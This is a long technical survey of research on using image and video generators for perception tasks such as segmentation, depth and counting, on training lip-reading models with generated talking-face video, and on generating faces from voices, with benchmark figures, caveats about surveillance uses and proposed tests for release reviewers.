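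Negative results are harder to trust because the method can fail even when the model has the ability being tested. In Clark and Jaini's tests, shrinking ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels cut Stable Diffusion's accuracy from 61.9% to 15.5%. Imagen consists of a small generator and two models that enlarge its pictures, and only the generator classified well. Before recording a failure, a reviewer should try several picture sizes, use a few labeled examples to adjust how much weight each noise level gets, and confirm that the same set-up can pass an easy test, such as telling a red object from a gray one.

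Users of a website that returns only finished pictures can't score captions. They can instead collect 240 pictures per label and give them to DINOv2, as Qi and colleagues did, or upload a photograph and ask the generator to mark the answer on it.

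## Prompting and fine-tuning image and video generators to perceive

An image editor that can turn a car red on request may also be able to turn every car red and everything else black, which produces a map of where the cars are. Far more people can try this than can score captions, because it needs only an ordinary editing interface.

### From a prompt to a score

In Cityscapes, the set of street scenes, the task is to assign every pixel of a photograph to a class. Gabeur and colleagues did this with their tuned image generator, which they call Vision Banana, as follows:

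1. The prompt lists the classes and gives each a color, for example red for "person" and blue for "sky".
2. The model returns a picture of the same scene in flat colors.
3. A short program gives each pixel the class whose color is nearest. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 250, 8 and 3 is closest to pure red (255, 0, 0), so it counts as "person".
4. Another program compares this map with the benchmark's own labels.

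The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). Suppose the labels mark 10,000 pixels as "person" and the model paints 9,000 pixels red, 8,000 of them correctly. The two areas share 8,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so the IoU for "person" is 8,000/11,000, or about 0.73. The average over all classes is the mean IoU, which papers often give as a percentage.

A model that outlined every person perfectly but painted them all the wrong color would score zero for "person". The score therefore depends on how well the model follows the color instructions as well as how well it recognizes people, and a low score could result from a failure at either.

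Distances need a finer code. Gabeur and colleagues convert a distance of d meters into a number between 0 and 1:

u = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

The number sets a position along a path through the possible colors, from black to white, and the decoder reverses the steps. Half of the path covers the first 4.1 meters, and only about 3.5% covers the range from 30 to 50 meters, so the code is much finer for near objects. In one informal check, the model estimated the distance to a point in a photograph of the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto at 13.71 meters, about 6.5% more than the 12.87 meters given by Google Maps.

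Researchers also adapted earlier image generators to perception tasks. Marigold (2024) turned a diffusion image generator into a depth estimator, and InstructCV (2023) trained one to return the answers to several vision tasks as pictures. Gabeur and colleagues argue that such conversions lost much of the original model's generality. Researchers are now testing whether a generator can do these tasks with no further training, or with so little that it remains a good generator.

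### Prompting a video generator

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 without extra training. They gave it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it returned an eight-second video in which, for example, objects turn a flat color one by one. They generated 18,384 videos. They judged 62 tasks by eye, with 12 attempts at each, and measured seven more numerically, using Veo 2 for comparison.

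In the tasks judged by eye, Veo 3 removed blur in all 12 attempts, outlined edges in 11, marked named points in seven and separated objects in four. The blur result is weak evidence of how well the model would restore blurred faces, because all 12 attempts used the same picture and a sharp picture can look right even if the model invented the details.

The numerical results are more informative, but most of them describe the best of ten attempts. On 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects each, Veo 3 reached a mean IoU of 0.74, about the same as Google's first Nano Banana image generator and below a specialist tool. To get that figure, the group generated ten videos per photograph, compared their roughly 1,900 frames with the correct answer, and took the best frame. A user with a new photograph couldn't do this, because they wouldn't have the correct answer. The group also reports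 scores for the last frame, which a user could pick out.

Veo 3 did much better than Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. In small mazes, Veo 3 found a legal route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. In another test, the models had to line up between one and nine animals so that a program could count them. Veo 3 got the number right within ten attempts in up to 93% of cases, while Veo 2 was around chance, which is 69% for ten random guesses.

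A language model may be partly responsible for these results, because Google's programming interface uses one to rewrite each prompt before it reaches the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues treated the two models as one system and thought that the language model had probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes, a symmetry puzzle or a robot navigation task by itself. They describe no such check for outlining objects, but although a rewritten prompt might name the objects, it could hardly supply their exact outlines.

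Prompt wording also mattered a great deal. In the symmetry puzzle, the best and worst of ten prompts differed by 40 percentage points on simple shapes and 64 on random patterns. Asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the object-outlining score from 0.66 to 0.74, possibly because green screens are common in video. A reviewer who gets a poor result from one prompt has therefore learned very little about the model.

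A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a less favorable account in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 tasks in 12 categories, including counting, fine visual detail and medical images. Each model made six videos per task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4. Veo 3 averaged 1.45, and OpenAI's Sora 2, the best of the six models, averaged 1.72. Both scored below 0.6 for following instructions.

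Veo 3 could usually find a conspicuous object such as a handbag, but sometimes lost a small motorcycle in a cluttered scene. It could not find a tiny, indistinct object even when the prompt hinted at where it was. In the counting tasks, objects often moved or changed during the video, and zooming in on medical images distorted them.

The two studies are compatible because Wiedemer and colleagues mostly tested whether Veo 3 could do a task at least once, whereas Guo and colleagues averaged over all attempts. MME-CoF is also a rough measure, with about five tasks per category and an automatic grader that rewards smooth, stable video as well as correct content. Both studies are more than a year old, and Veo improved so much in one generation that newer video generators may well do better.

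### Prompting image generators

Di, Wang and Xie (2026) ran a stricter test of untuned models in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*. Their benchmark, ProbeGen, takes 500 pictures from each of 11 published test sets and allows one attempt per picture. Depending on the task, the generators had to paint a described object white on a black background, draw a depth map in which nearer means brighter, or put a red dot on each object for a program to count. The same decoders processed every generator's output.

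The table shows the best untuned generator on six of the test sets. It leaves out one generator's depth results because its developers had trained it on depth examples.

| Task | Best untuned generator | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Outline an object described indirectly (ReasonSeg), IoU | Nano Banana 2, 70.3 | SAM 3 with a language model, 62.5 |
| Outline an object in a painting, IoU | Nano Banana 2, 82.5 | Qwen3-VL-SAMTok, 75.5 |
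| Outline an object in a manga drawing, IoU | Nano Banana Pro, 55.9 | SAM 3 with a language model, 18.0 |
| Outline an object described directly (RefCOCO), IoU | Nano Banana Pro, 70.7 | Qwen3-VL-SAMTok, 79.4 (trained on this set) |
| Indoor depth, average error | GPT-Image-2, 11.2% | Depth Anything V2, 4.5% |
| Count objects, average error | Nano Banana 2, 7.3 objects | CountGD++, 16.7 objects |

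ReasonSeg's prompts describe objects indirectly, for example "the source of the dairy we eat" for a cow. SAM 3, a specialist tool for outlining objects, needs a language model to interpret such phrases. Di and colleagues paired it with two versions of Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, and scored 60.7 with the smaller and 62.5 with the larger.

Nano Banana 2's lead over these pipelines is probably due largely to the language model they use. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same role, SAM 3 reaches 77.0 on ReasonSeg in Gabeur and colleagues' comparison. The two figures come from different set-ups, and Di and colleagues used only a sample of the pictures in most datasets, but the gap is large. An untuned generator can match a makeshift pipeline on indirect descriptions, but it does not clearly beat the best one.

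The generator's lead on paintings and manga is harder to explain that way, at least for manga, where no specialist scored close to it. Di and colleagues chose these sets partly because a generator's training data is unlikely to contain many outlined manga drawings. Specialists did better on ordinary photographs, which resemble their training data.

They were also much faster. Depth Anything V2 processed 828 pictures a minute on one graphics processor, while Qwen-Edit-2511, an open-weight image editor, processed 1.5 on the same kind of hardware. The hosted generators returned between one and about three pictures a minute, though that includes network delays. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which belongs to neither group and outputs its count as text, had the lowest average counting error, at 4.4 objects, but it made larger mistakes than the best generators on some pictures.

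Several generators failed outright, in two main ways:

- Some redrew the scene. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 returned the right kind of picture, but objects had shifted or changed, so the answer no longer lined up with the photograph.
- Others did not do the task. Seedream 4.5 could not produce a usable mask, and four open models that Di and colleagues tried separately returned the photograph with something like a color filter over it.

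Better wording raised the scores of some models in the second group. When the prompt specified that the object should be white and the rest black, Seedream 5.0 rose from 8.0 to 40.1 on one test and GPT-Image-2 from 24.6 to 52.5. The two Nano Banana models hardly changed. A generator that scores poorly at first may therefore be more capable than its score suggests.

Counting by dots can also fail because the program confuses the dots with red things already in the picture or counts touching dots as one. No generator could reliably draw surface-normal maps, which use color to show which way each surface faces. Some produced maps that looked convincing but were entirely wrong, and a reviewer judging them by eye might well record a success.

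### Fine-tuning Nano Banana Pro

Many of the failures above concern the format of the answer, which a little training can fix. To make Vision Banana, Gabeur and colleagues continued training Nano Banana Pro on its original data with a very small share of vision tasks mixed in. The outline examples came from web pictures labeled by in-house models, and the depth and surface examples came from computer-generated scenes. None of the training data came from the benchmarks.

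The table separates rivals that had not trained on a benchmark's data from those that had. It also shows where a language model helped.

| Benchmark | Vision Banana | Best rival without training on it | Best rival trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 69.9 | SAM 3, 65.2 | SegMan-L, 84.2 |
| RefCOCOg (direct descriptions) | 73.8 | SAM 3 + Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.4 | X-SAM, 83.8 |
| ReasonSeg | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | SAM 3 + Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.0 | LISA, 65.0 |
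| SA-Co/Gold (separate objects) | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | OWLv2, 24.6 | SAM 3 + Llama 3.2, 61.2 |
| Distance in meters, four sets | 0.929 | Depth Anything 3, 0.918 | None listed |

The claim that Vision Banana beats the specialists thus holds only among models that were not trained on the benchmark's training set. Someone with labeled examples of street scenes who wants to label more would still choose a specialist, which scores 14 points higher on Cityscapes.

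Vision Banana's lead over DINO-X, an older specialist model, on SA-Co/Gold comes almost entirely from the language model, Gemini. In this test, a model has to outline each instance of a named thing, but most of the pictures don't contain it. Gemini first decided whether the thing was present, and Vision Banana drew outlines only when Gemini decided it was. The overall score is the quality of the outlines multiplied by the accuracy of these yes-or-no decisions. Vision Banana scored 56.0 on outlines and 47.5 overall, while DINO-X scored 55.2 and 21.3. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that the older systems would benefit from the same help.

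On ReasonSeg, Gemini turned each indirect question into a plain description for Vision Banana. SAM 3 also used Gemini, so this comparison is fairer. Vision Banana did not use Gemini on Cityscapes or to estimate distance.

The distance score is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Depth Anything 3 scored higher on two of the four sets, one of indoor scenes and one of driving scenes. Vision Banana's average was higher largely because of another indoor set, where it scored 0.917 against 0.838. Depth Anything 3 also uses information about the camera's optics. Vision Banana doesn't need it, which matters for pictures found online, where the camera is often unknown. On a second driving set, Vision Banana scored 0.643, well below another specialist model's 0.840.

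The tuning left image generation about as good as before. Human judges preferred Vision Banana's images to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time when the models generated images from text, and 47.8% when they edited existing ones. One model can therefore serve as both a commercial image generator and a general vision tool.

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary knowledge and that tuning only unlocked it. ProbeGen supports this for outlines. Nano Banana Pro scored 67.1 on RefCOCOg without tuning, compared with 73.8 for Vision Banana, although the two scores come from different prompts and samples. The evidence is less clear for surface normals. No untuned generator could draw them, while Vision Banana drew them better on average than the specialists in indoor scenes. The tuning may have unlocked a hidden ability or taught a new one.

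### Repeating the conversion with open models

Outsiders can't download Nano Banana Pro, so only Google could have made Vision Banana. In November 2026 two groups independently tried the same conversion on open-weight generators, and both called the result Open Vision Banana.

In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the generator FLUX.2 Klein on public data. The larger version scored 65.6 on Cityscapes in a single attempt, about the same as SAM 3, without training on any Cityscapes pictures. The group then had it label each photograph 20 times with different colors and took a majority vote for every pixel, which raised the score to 73.9, above Vision Banana's 69.9. The vote mostly corrected objects that the model had found but painted in another class's color. The versions trained without benchmark data remained well behind Vision Banana on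 direct and indirect descriptions.

FLUX.2 Klein started out much weaker than Nano Banana Pro. The smaller version scored 24.1 on ReasonSeg before tuning, even with a language model rewriting the questions, and 67.9 afterwards. Training one variant of this model took about 73 hours on 16 data-center processors, or roughly 1,200 processor-hours, which is within reach of a university or a small company. Jadon and colleagues released the tuned models, so others don't need to repeat the work.

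The other attempt, *Open Vision Banana* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), went less well. The group trained a small add-on to the generator Qwen-Image-2.1 instead of the whole network. Their main versions scored between 29.8 and 38.6 on Cityscapes and trailed Vision Banana on every benchmark. In indoor scenes, the model learned which things were nearer but not how far away they were. When the group used the true depths to correct each picture's overall scale, about 90% of pixels were close enough. Without the correction, the share varied between 11% and 50% during training.

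Lin and colleagues also found that the model's Cityscapes accuracy tended to fall while its training error on held-out examples was still improving. A developer who watched only that error would have kept one of the worse versions. The groups used different base models, data and methods, so it is hard to tell which choice mattered most. Still, a release review that relied on an attempt like the second one would have seriously underestimated what users can do with an open-weight generator.

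### From objects to surveillance

These results do not show that image or video generators can identify people. The benchmarks test how well generators trace outlines, estimate distances and count, but not whether they can tell who someone is, how old they are or where a photograph was taken.

The example that comes closest to picking out an individual is from Gabeur and colleagues, where Vision Banana marks a man in a pink T-shirt in white and another man in green. An operator could use this to find everyone in a pink shirt in a set of photographs. It would not show that the same man appears in two of them, and it would miss him once he changed his shirt.

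Crowds are also difficult for Vision Banana. On the crowded scenes in SA-Co/Gold, it scored 34.4 when paired with Gemini, while SAM 3 scored 61.1, though SAM 3 had trained on that kind of data. In one picture, Vision Banana missed several people. The program that separates its colored shapes also discards anything smaller than 0.02% of the picture. In a picture of about a million pixels, that would remove a distant figure 10 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall.

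Distance estimates could in principle reveal a person's height, which can be calculated from their distance, their size in the picture and some information about the camera. But Vision Banana's average distance error over six sets was 11.6%, which would put the height of someone 175 centimeters tall off by about 20 centimeters, too much to tell most adults apart by height.

Generators are slow, which limits their use on video. One camera sampled once a second produces 86,400 pictures a day. At two pictures a minute, a hosted generator would need 30 days to process them, unless the operator paid for many requests at once. Qwen3-VL-SAMTok, which outlines objects at 54 pictures a minute on a single processor, would need just over a day. For now, a generator makes more sense for a few unusual pictures than for continuous monitoring. Wiedemer and colleagues expect costs to fall, as they have for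 language models.

Di and colleagues suggest that the same approach could extend to body pose, where the generator would mark each joint with a differently colored dot, and to personal attributes, where it would write its answer on the picture, but they tested neither. Their counting results suggest that a language model that reads the picture directly may do better when the answer is a word or a number. A reviewer worried about guesses at age or location should therefore also test any language model that comes with the generator.

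The question remains open without this evidence, and a reviewer can't use Cityscapes scores to settle it either way. Reviewers can adapt the test for voice cloners by replacing the recordings with photographs of volunteers in different clothes, then measuring how often the generator matches the same person across pictures. A second test would measure how far its age guesses are from people's actual ages. For an open-weight model, reviewers should also repeat the tests after some fine-tuning, because prompting alone would not have revealed most of what FLUX.2 Klein could learn to do.

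## Training lip-readers on generated talking faces

A talking-face generator can't write a transcript, but it can supply training material for a lip-reading model.

Lip-reading takes a lot of training because lips reveal less than sound does. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that English has about 40 distinct speech sounds but only about 10 to 13 visemes, or groups of sounds that look alike on the lips. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look nearly identical, so a lip-reading model must learn which words tend to go together as well as what mouths look like. It usually learns both from video with transcripts.

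LRS3, a collection of TED talks and the usual English benchmark for lip-reading, has only about 438 hours of transcribed video for training. A lip animator makes more by turning transcribed audio recordings into videos of talking faces, each with the transcript of its recording.

Another way to get more training data is to use a speech recognizer to transcribe existing video, since plenty of it has sound but no transcript. The mouth movements are then real, although the transcripts contain some errors. A generator is less useful to someone who can do this.

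Chen, Qin and colleagues tried a version of training on generated video in *DualLip* (2020), before Liu and colleagues presented the idea as new in 2023. *DualLip* trained a lip generator and a lip-reading model together. The generator turned unpaired text into video for the lip-reading model to train on, and the lip-reading model transcribed unpaired video for the generator. Its lip-reading model reached a word error rate (WER) of 2.7% on GRID, a set of formulaic sentences such as "place blue in b 7 please".

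### The lip animator in SynthVSR

Liu and colleagues' system, SynthVSR, works with ordinary speech. Its animation network takes a picture of a mouth, a recording and a description of how the head turns. Software cuts the recording into 200-millisecond pieces, one starting every 40 milliseconds, and the network draws one frame for each piece, producing video at 25 frames a second.

To train the animator, the group gave it the first frame and the sound of real clips and had it reproduce the rest. This took about 1,370 hours of real video, but no transcripts. The training minimized a weighted sum of four penalties:

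L = L(frame) + 0.2 × L(sequence) + 300 × L(pixel) + L(lip-reader)

The first two penalties come from separate networks trained to distinguish generated video from real video, one using single frames and the other using motion. The pixel penalty is the difference between the generated frames and the real ones. The penalties have different scales, so the weight of 300 does not make the pixel penalty 300 times as important.

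For the last penalty, a lip-reading model that has already finished training processes both the real clip and the generated one:

L(lip-reader) = 250 × ‖z − z′‖₁ + 10 × KL(y, y′)

Here z and z′ are the visual features that the model extracts from the real and generated clips, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between them. Similarly, y and y′ are the probabilities that the model gives to possible pieces of text for each clip, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. If the model gives "word" a probability of 80% for the real clip and 30% for the generated one, the penalty pushes the animator toward a mouth shape that brings the two probabilities closer.

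The group then paired each of its sound recordings with a random picture from a set of 202,599 faces and generated the 3,652 hours of video.

### What the generated video added

The table shows WER on the LRS3 test set. WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. A model that outputs four wrong words for one spoken word, for example, scores 400%.

| Real video with transcripts | Real video only | With generated video | With a language model too |
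|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.3% | – |
| 30 hours | 104.0% | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| 438 hours | 36.7% | 28.4% | 27.9% |
| 3,068 hours | 21.2% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| 3,068 hours, larger model | – | 18.2% | 16.9% |

The 3,068 hours consist of LRS3 and 2,630 hours of other video that a speech recognizer had transcribed. The language model favors likely word sequences.

The group's error rate fell from 36.7% with LRS3 alone to 16.9% at best, but most of the improvement came from real video. The machine-transcribed footage cut the rate by 15.5 percentage points. Generated clips then removed another 1.8 points, tripling the model's size removed 1.2, and adding the language model removed 1.3. Generated clips helped far more when real video was scarcer, removing 8.3 points when there were 438 hours of it. The test set is small, at 0.9 hours. At 160 words a minute, it would have fewer than 9,000 words,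 so 1.8 points is a difference of about 155 words.

With 30 hours of labeled video, the generated clips cut the word error rate from 104% to 44.7%, but the animator that produced them had been trained on those 1,370 hours of real footage. AV-HuBERT, a widely used lip-reading model that first trains on video without transcripts, reached 46.1% with the same 30 labeled hours and 1,759 unlabeled ones. The generated clips were therefore about as useful as a large stock of unlabeled video.

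Liu and colleagues also varied one ingredient at a time, starting from LRS3 alone:

| Training video | WER |
|---|---|
| LRS3 alone | 36.7% |
| Plus 944 hours of animated audiobooks | 30.8% |
| The same, but without the lip-reader penalty | 32.2% |
| The same, but with only 5,090 mouth pictures, all from LRS3 | 32.1% |
| The same, but with a computer voice reading the text | 32.9% |
| Plus all 3,652 generated hours | 28.4% |

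Each generated clip adds new sentences as well as new mouth movements, so a lip-reading model could improve just by learning which words are common. The second, third and fourth rows use identical transcripts, which helps separate the two effects. Better lip movements and more varied mouths each lowered the error rate by more than a point, so at least some of the gain came from the video.

For the computer-voice test, the group had a text-to-speech program read the audiobook transcripts aloud, then generated talking-face video from that speech. This gained 3.8 points, compared with 5.9 for the real recordings. Someone with a speech generator and a lip animator can therefore make useful training video from text alone, and text is easier to find than recordings.

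The group also checked whether a lip-reading model trained only on real video could read the animator's output. Without the lip-reader penalty, the word error rate was 106.8%, so the model could hardly read the clips. Yet training on clips from the same animator had lowered the error rate on real video from 36.7% to 32.2%. So if an existing lip-reading model produces nonsense from a generator's clips, a reviewer can't conclude that the clips are useless for training.

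### LipGen and languages with little video

*LipGen* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a newer, diffusion-based portrait animator and gained much less. Its model had to recognize which of 500 words someone was saying in a clip of about 1.2 seconds. Adding 400,000 generated clips raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.0%. On a harder version of the test, in which software had turned many of the faces by 15 to 60 degrees, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.8%. The final system reached 92.8% on the ordinary test, but the other 0.8 points came from teaching the model to recognize visemes and from changing how it weighs different moments in a clip.

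The group already had 488,766 real training clips, and it generated more by pairing their audio with new faces. The generated clips therefore added people and angles but no new speech, which probably explains why the gain was small and mostly in the test with turned faces.

Languages with less video have more to gain from generated video. Buitrago and colleagues had 206 hours of real Spanish video and added 512 hours made with Wav2Lip, an open lip animator from 2020. The table gives the WER of models given only silent video.

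| Spanish test set | Real video | Generated video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIP-RTVE (television) | 90.4% | 97.4% | 68.0% |
| CMU-MOSEAS | 90.7% | 97.0% | 67.1% |
| MuAViC (less controlled) | 102.0% | 101.9% | 98.0% |

Adding generated clips to the training data improved a nearly useless lip-reading model so that it got about a third of the words right on two of the tests. The clips made little difference on less controlled footage. The combined training set was more than three times the size of the real one, so the comparison shows how much a user could gain by adding generated video, but not whether an hour of it is as good as an hour of real video.

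The results for models that use both sound and lips are weaker evidence. Adding the generated video cut the WER on LIP-RTVE from 9.3% to 8.1%, but a model trained only on the sound from the combined set scored 8.6%, which also beats 9.3%. The same happened on the other two tests. Much of the improvement probably came from the additional 512 hours of real Spanish speech rather than the generated video.

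Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios*, avoided this problem in Catalan by training the audio-only and audiovisual models on the same recordings. With 723 hours of generated video and no real Catalan video, the audiovisual model had a WER of 19.6%, against 23.1% for the audio-only model. On silent video, however, the WER was 105%. The generated mouths opened slightly before the sound, as real ones do, but their opening changed about 30% less from one frame to the next than in real Spanish television footage. The authors think this is partly because real heads move and the generated ones don't.

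Models trained only on generated clips failed to read silent video in English, Spanish and Catalan. Training a lip-reading model for a new language still requires some real footage, which is becoming easier to find. *VSRo-200* (2026) offers 200 hours of Romanian podcasts, all transcribed by machine and half also transcribed by hand. *LRW-Persian* (2025) has more than 414,000 clips of single words from Persian television. Generated video can add to such collections, but they also show that a speech recognizer and a television archive can provide much of the training data that generated video is meant to supply.

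### Lip-reading in 2026

The lowest LRS3 error rate in Yeo and colleagues' comparison is 12.8%, from a 2024 model trained on 100,000 hours of transcribed video. A model trained on 90,000 hours had an error rate of 17.0%, slightly worse than SynthVSR. Yeo and colleagues' own model reached 19.4% with only 433 labeled hours, after its visual part had learned from 3,305 hours of unlabeled video. In 2018, a leading model trained on 1,519 hours had an error rate of 58.9%.

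These figures are for videos of people giving talks. *From Hype to Insight* (Jain and Harte, 2025) also reports results on WildVSR, a test set of more varied YouTube videos. The WER of Auto-AVSR, an open lip-reading model, doubles from 19.1% on LRS3 to 38.6% on WildVSR. The WER of Jain and Harte's best model rises from 24.7% to 47.0%.

Lip-reading models can fail on even simple sentences if they were trained on different footage. *AVSRBench* (2026) tested three leading models on silent GRID video and found error rates of 66.5%, 83.8% and 116.4%. One model transcribed "lay white in c 1 again" as "please wine i'll see what". *DualLip*, which trained on GRID itself, had an error rate of 2.7%.

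Jain and Harte argue that recent progress has come mainly from more data and better use of language, rather than better visual recognition of lip movements. Auto-AVSR's error rate on LRS3 fell from 33.0% with 818 hours of labeled video to 19.1% with 3,448 hours. By contrast, when Jain and Harte connected the same visual model to four different large language models, the results differed by only 1.5 points. *Head-Pose-Aware Visual Speech Recognition with FiLM Modulation* (2026) also finds that lip-reading models depend heavily on large-scale pretraining.

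Yeo and colleagues' later results complicate the part of Jain and Harte's argument about data. With the visual model from AV-HuBERT and no additional video, they lowered the error rate from 28.6% to 21.9%. Their language model first fills in the words it predicts with the highest confidence, then uses them to work out the ambiguous ones, whereas earlier systems generated words from left to right. The improvement came from handling language better, which fits the other half of the argument.

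*The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) compared models with people on 2,189 isolated words, with no sentence context to help. The people, native English speakers watching silent clips, got 83% of the words wrong. The best version of Auto-AVSR got 65% wrong, but the other three models did worse than the people. How easy a word was to see correlated much more strongly with how many visemes people got right (0.88) than with how many the best model got right (0.29). The models' errors were more closely related to how rare a word was in their training data.

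Part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.29 comes from how it was measured. The score for how easy a word is to see comes from the same people's guesses, and their results are averaged over at least ten viewers, while a model makes a single guess. The finding about rare words avoids this problem because it compares two explanations for the same models' errors. But its correlations are modest, averaging 0.35 for word frequency and 0.22 for visual clarity.

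A model that relies on likely phrases makes mistakes that are hard to spot. One model in the study transcribed "gondola" as "you are still alive". Someone reading a transcript of a silent conversation would have no obvious reason to doubt such a sentence.

### Lip-readers in the training of talking faces

*Seeing What You Said* shows that training with a lip-reading model can make generated talking faces much easier to lip-read. Its generator, TalkLip, was trained on just 29 hours of video, with a lip-reading model penalizing unreadable mouth movements. In testing, a larger lip-reading model had a word error rate (WER) of 82.1% on video from Wav2Lip, 23.4% on video from the best version of TalkLip and 23.8% on real video. Removing the lip-reading penalty from a simpler version of TalkLip raised the WER from 45.7% to 103.6%.

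The grader was a larger version of the model that had supplied the penalty, so TalkLip may have learned to produce mouth movements that this family of models reads easily. A grader with a different design also scored TalkLip as more readable than real video, although it had help from the correct text. People noticed less of a difference when fifteen viewers rated how readable the mouths were on a scale of 1 to 5, giving TalkLip 3.76 and Wav2Lip 3.38.

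Better lip-reading models can thus help generators produce more readable talking faces, which in turn are better training material for lip-reading models. In SynthVSR, the lip-reader penalty lowered the error rate by 1.4 points in one round of this cycle. Neither study shows that repeating the cycle would keep lowering the error rate, and a generator tuned to one lip-reading model might eventually pass that model's mistakes on to the next.

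If a feature list includes "readable lips", a release reviewer has reason to test for lip-reading. The reviewer should also check whether the download includes the lip-reading model that supplied the penalty, just as they would check for a voice cloner's encoder.

### Assistive and covert uses

Lip-reading models could give deaf people captions when there is no usable sound, and give a voice to people who can't speak. *Towards Accurate Lip-to-Speech Synthesis in-the-Wild* (2024) describes a system for a man with ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control, who can mouth words but not voice them. The system reads his lips with a word error rate of about 37% and speaks the text in time with his mouth.

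Talking-face generators can also help people learn to lip-read. Agarwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Towards MOOCs for Lipreading*, gave 50 people in India with hearing loss quizzes on real and generated videos, and found no significant difference in their scores. The videos may still not be equally good, because the difference for single words could plausibly have been as large as 1.6 points out of 20. The participants did better with an Indian accent than an American one on two of the three kinds of quiz. Generated lessons have an advantage here, because recording actors in every accent is expensive.

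The same lip-reading models could transcribe people who don't know anyone is filming them. Three of the *LipGen* paper's authors work at a defense technology institute of China's Academy of Military Sciences, and the paper cites another called "Lip-reading by surveillance cameras". But Hao and colleagues did not test surveillance footage, and neither did the other studies described here. Their models typically use a close 96-by-96-pixel crop of the mouth. In a wide shot from a security camera, a mouth may be only a few pixels across.

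A lip-reading system with a given error rate is also more useful to someone who cooperates with it. The man with ALS can face the camera, record training examples and repeat himself when the system gets a sentence wrong, while a person watched through a café window does none of this. But an eavesdropper may not need a full transcript. Even with 39% of the words wrong, as on WildVSR, a transcript could still contain a name or show the subject of a conversation, though it could also get either one wrong.

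### Measuring the effect of a new generator

The test proposed earlier compares identical lip-reading models trained with and without a generator's clips. The results would be easier to interpret if another copy were trained on clips that a free animator such as Wav2Lip makes from the same recordings, which would show how much of the gain was already available. Every copy, including the one trained without generated clips, should also use a language model trained on the transcripts of those recordings, so that gains from new sentences alone are less likely to be mistaken for better lip-reading.

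Suppose a lip-reader trained only on real footage has a word error rate of 35% on silent video of volunteers. Adding the free animator's clips to the training data lowers the rate to 32%, and adding the new generator's clips instead lowers it to 31%. The new clips reduce the error rate by four points, but the free animator's clips already reduce it by three. The one-point difference could be chance, so the reviewer should train each version several times from different random starting points and check whether it persists.

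How much the generator helps will depend strongly on the amount of real footage, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests. A reviewer who uses only a large English collection could therefore miss most of the benefit in a language like Spanish or Romanian, so the test should also include a small collection. It should also include video less tidy than a TED talk, because Buitrago and colleagues' large gains on two test sets nearly vanished on the third.

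## Generating a face from a voice, a hidden face or a stored template

Silent video of a speaker contains at least some of the words, but a voice recording or a blurred or blacked-out face may contain much less information about what the person looks like. The value of a generated portrait depends on how much of that information survives in the input. The generator makes up the rest from what it learned about other faces, so it will draw details such as eyelashes even when the input contains no information about them.

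### How far a clue narrows the search

Suppose a voice message is equally likely to have come from any of a million people, and the voice reveals the caller's sex and an age band that one person in seven shares. Knowing the sex leaves about 500,000 candidates, and the age band cuts them to about 71,000. This doesn't identify anybody, but it could help an investigator who also has a list of people who were near the telephone.

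The shortfall can be measured in bits, each of which halves a list of candidates. Picking one person out of N takes log₂ N bits, or about 19.9 for a million people. The caller's sex supplies 1 bit and the age band supplies log₂ 7, or about 2.8, so about 16 bits are still missing. A portrait must still show a particular nose, hairline and chin, so the generator fills in ones that are plausible for someone of that sex and age. It could draw any of about 71,000 of the million people without contradicting the recording.

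Rare traits narrow a list of candidates much faster than common ones. In the earlier example of the unsigned letter, the dialect and occupation together supplied more than 12 bits of identifying information. A voice with an unusual accent or a speech disorder could reveal far more about who is speaking than an ordinary voice.

A generator cannot recover details that are in neither its input nor its training data, but it may produce the right face from a celebrity's voice if its training data linked the two.

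### The first voice-to-face generators

Oh, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Speech2Face*, used YouTube videos of more than 100,000 people, from which they took about 1.7 million training pairs of a voice clip and a face. Their system works as follows:

1. A face recognition network converts a video frame of the speaker into an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
2. A second network receives up to six seconds of the same person's speech and learns to predict those numbers.
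3. A decoder, which the group trained separately, turns the predicted numbers into a picture of a face looking straight ahead with a neutral expression.

Nobody had to label the speakers' age or sex, because each video already pairs a voice with a face. To check the results, the group ran a commercial face-analysis program on each speaker's real and generated faces. The program assigned both faces the same sex 94% of the time. Its ethnicity labels for the two faces agreed well for white and Asian speakers and less well for Black and Indian speakers, who appeared less often in the training data.

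Some facial measurements matched too, but only loosely. Over 1,000 test images, the correlation between the face drawn from the voice and a face drawn from the speaker's photograph was 0.35 for nose width and 0.11 for jaw width. The highest correlation was 0.38, for the proportions of the nose, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. Even that may not reflect individual likeness, because noses differ on average between men and women and between populations, so a system that got only sex and ancestry right would also produce some correlation.

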